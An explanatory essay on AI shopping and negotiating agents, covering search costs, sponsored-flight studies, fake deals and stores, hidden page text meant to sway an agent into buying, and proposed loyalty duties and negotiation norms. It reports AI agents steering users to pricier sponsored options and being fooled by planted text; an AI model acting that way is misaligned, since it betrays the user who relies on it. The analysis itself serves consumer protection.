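His argument starts from how firms profit from customers' limited time and attention. A writer who subscribed online to the New York Times found that he could cancel only by telephone, never got round to calling, and kept paying until his credit card was stolen. Among some 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites, only one or two in every thousand potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least a second. Firms can also make contracts such as phone tariffs hard to compare, so that customers cannot reward the better company by switching to it.

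An AI agent can handle long phone calls and twenty pages of terms for a customer, and its use might also lower prices for everybody. Page cites the economist Peter Diamond's finding that even small search costs can, under some conditions, let firms charge monopoly prices. If visiting another shop takes $5 worth of a customer's time, any shop can charge up to $5 more than the others without losing her. Every shop reasons the same way, so the price climbs until it reaches what a monopolist would charge. If a visit takes only $1 worth of her time, the price climbs in smaller steps but still reaches that level. But an agent that collects twenty quotes at once can pick the lowest, so a shop that adds $5 loses the sale.

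This argument is strong for tasks where the agent can check the answer, such as cancelling a subscription, spotting a hidden fee or comparing prices for the same television. It is weaker where the agent has to judge quality or guess what the user wants, and it assumes that the agent works for the user.

### Who pays the agent

A shopper's AI agent may earn money from the sellers it chooses among. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington asked 23 language models to book a flight and gave them a reason to favour a sponsored airline. Fifteen of the models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026). This shows what could happen if a platform set up its agent this way, but not how many platforms do.

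The agent also holds the information a seller most wants, including the user's budget and deadline. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", because they get more data and trust while bearing less responsibility. A user whose agent told the seller her spending limit would be worse off than if she had no agent.

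A natural safeguard is to place AI agents under a legal duty of loyalty to their users. Human agents generally owe their clients this duty and may not take a secret commission from the other side. For AI agents, legislators could ban payments from sellers, or require the developer to prove that payments do not affect recommendations. Outsiders could test for such an effect by giving the agent the same task with and without a sponsored option and checking whether its choice changes. Loyalty is harder to define when one company provides both the buyer's and the seller's agents. A law firm would normally refuse to act for both sides, but a few developers supply most of the models, so the same rule would be hard to apply to them.

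Keeping an agent loyal to its users also costs them money, because they have to pay for it if sellers can't. Those who can't afford a good agent may get a weak one or none. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the negotiation competition between agents, told the Financial Times that capable models could give bargaining skill to people who could never hire a negotiator. She added that they could widen the gap if mainly the richest users had the best ones.

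### Whether the agent can be fooled

Even an AI agent that is perfectly loyal to its user can shop badly. In *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought the fake deal on 37% of them. Claude Opus never bought it. If the models made equal numbers of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average, so a shopper's risk depends heavily on which model she uses.

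The 37% applies only to trips where an agent encountered the fake. Suppose an agent saves its user $15 on an ordinary purchase and loses her $200 when it buys a fake. At a 37% failure rate, each fake it encounters costs her $74 on average, and she still comes out ahead if fakes turn up in fewer than about one purchase in six. Whether she would have fallen for the same offer herself matters more. If she wouldn't have, she could ask the agent to get her approval before buying from an unfamiliar shop, which takes her a few seconds.

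A shopper may not always spot a fake online store. Scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and AI shopping agents often cannot tell the copies from the originals, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*. Scammers can also keep testing fakes on an agent's model in private until one fools it.

Honest shops can confuse agents too. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and looking at product details carried a cost. A shop could exploit this by spreading the details over more pages, a trick that Page expects agents to defeat.

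Visa tested 22 agents on buying a television, a laptop and a hair appliance for simulated customers who did not volunteer everything they wanted. The agents succeeded about 57% of the time, and the best two, from Google and Meta, succeeded 82% of the time. The five most expensive averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%, Roberts reports. In many of the failures, the agent bought the wrong product or suggested nothing suitable. Each agent made only 15 shopping trips, so the exact ranking is uncertain. These models will improve, but so will sellers' methods, and a shop needs to find only one weakness to exploit an agent.

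American and EU rules on misleading practices also leave a gap, because they depend on whether a person would be misled. Suppose a shop hides text on its page that no customer can see but that persuades a customer's AI agent to buy. The customer never read the text, so it is unclear whether the shop misled her. A regulator could reasonably conclude that it did, since the shop got her money by deception, but legislators would do better to write this into law than to wait for a court to decide.

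### Norms for agents that negotiate

The companies that build AI agents have begun to consider how the agents should behave. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while allowing for a fair outcome. Colliander attributes the account to two people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment, and the report does not show what, if anything, the company has decided.

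Anthropic is studying what the article *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, calls "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. These include how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent without becoming paranoid. Anthropic has also explored having the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney.

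A signed mandate would help with the conflict between an AI agent's duty to its user and fairness to the other side. A lawyer who gives away a client's money because the other side deserves a better deal has betrayed the client, unless the client agreed to it. The same goes for an agent that makes concessions out of fairness. A user who has signed a mandate allowing such concessions has at least consented to them, though people who don't read licence agreements may not read a mandate either.

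The rules American lawyers follow could easily be applied to AI agents. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but the profession's model rules do not ordinarily treat a claim about the lowest acceptable settlement as a statement of material fact. Under the same rules, an agent could falsely say that $9,500 was its limit but could not invent a rival buyer. Developers might still prefer to forbid both, since one firm's agent repeats its bluffs to millions of people, who would learn to disbelieve it.

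Users may not lose much if their agents bargain fairly. In Anthropic's book exchange, which involved 201 employees, half of the agents were told to be ruthless and half to make sure that everyone else also got a book they liked. The ruthless ones did better by just 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, Colliander reports, while switching from the cheapest model to Opus improved results six times as much. These were colleagues swapping books, and ruthlessness might help far more in a salary negotiation. But if the pattern holds, norms about tone and honesty will do little for a person with the weaker model. Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need to be certified, much as brokers must pass a licensing exam, and tested on whether they have understood their client.

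A norm also binds only the agents of companies that adopt it. A buyer whose agent is truthful can get a worse deal when the seller's agent comes from a developer that allows bluffing. Competing developers could agree on common rules, as professions do, or legislators could impose a minimum standard. Consumer law already sets one for sellers by prohibiting lies about facts, and a regulator could start enforcing it against negotiating agents without a new statute.
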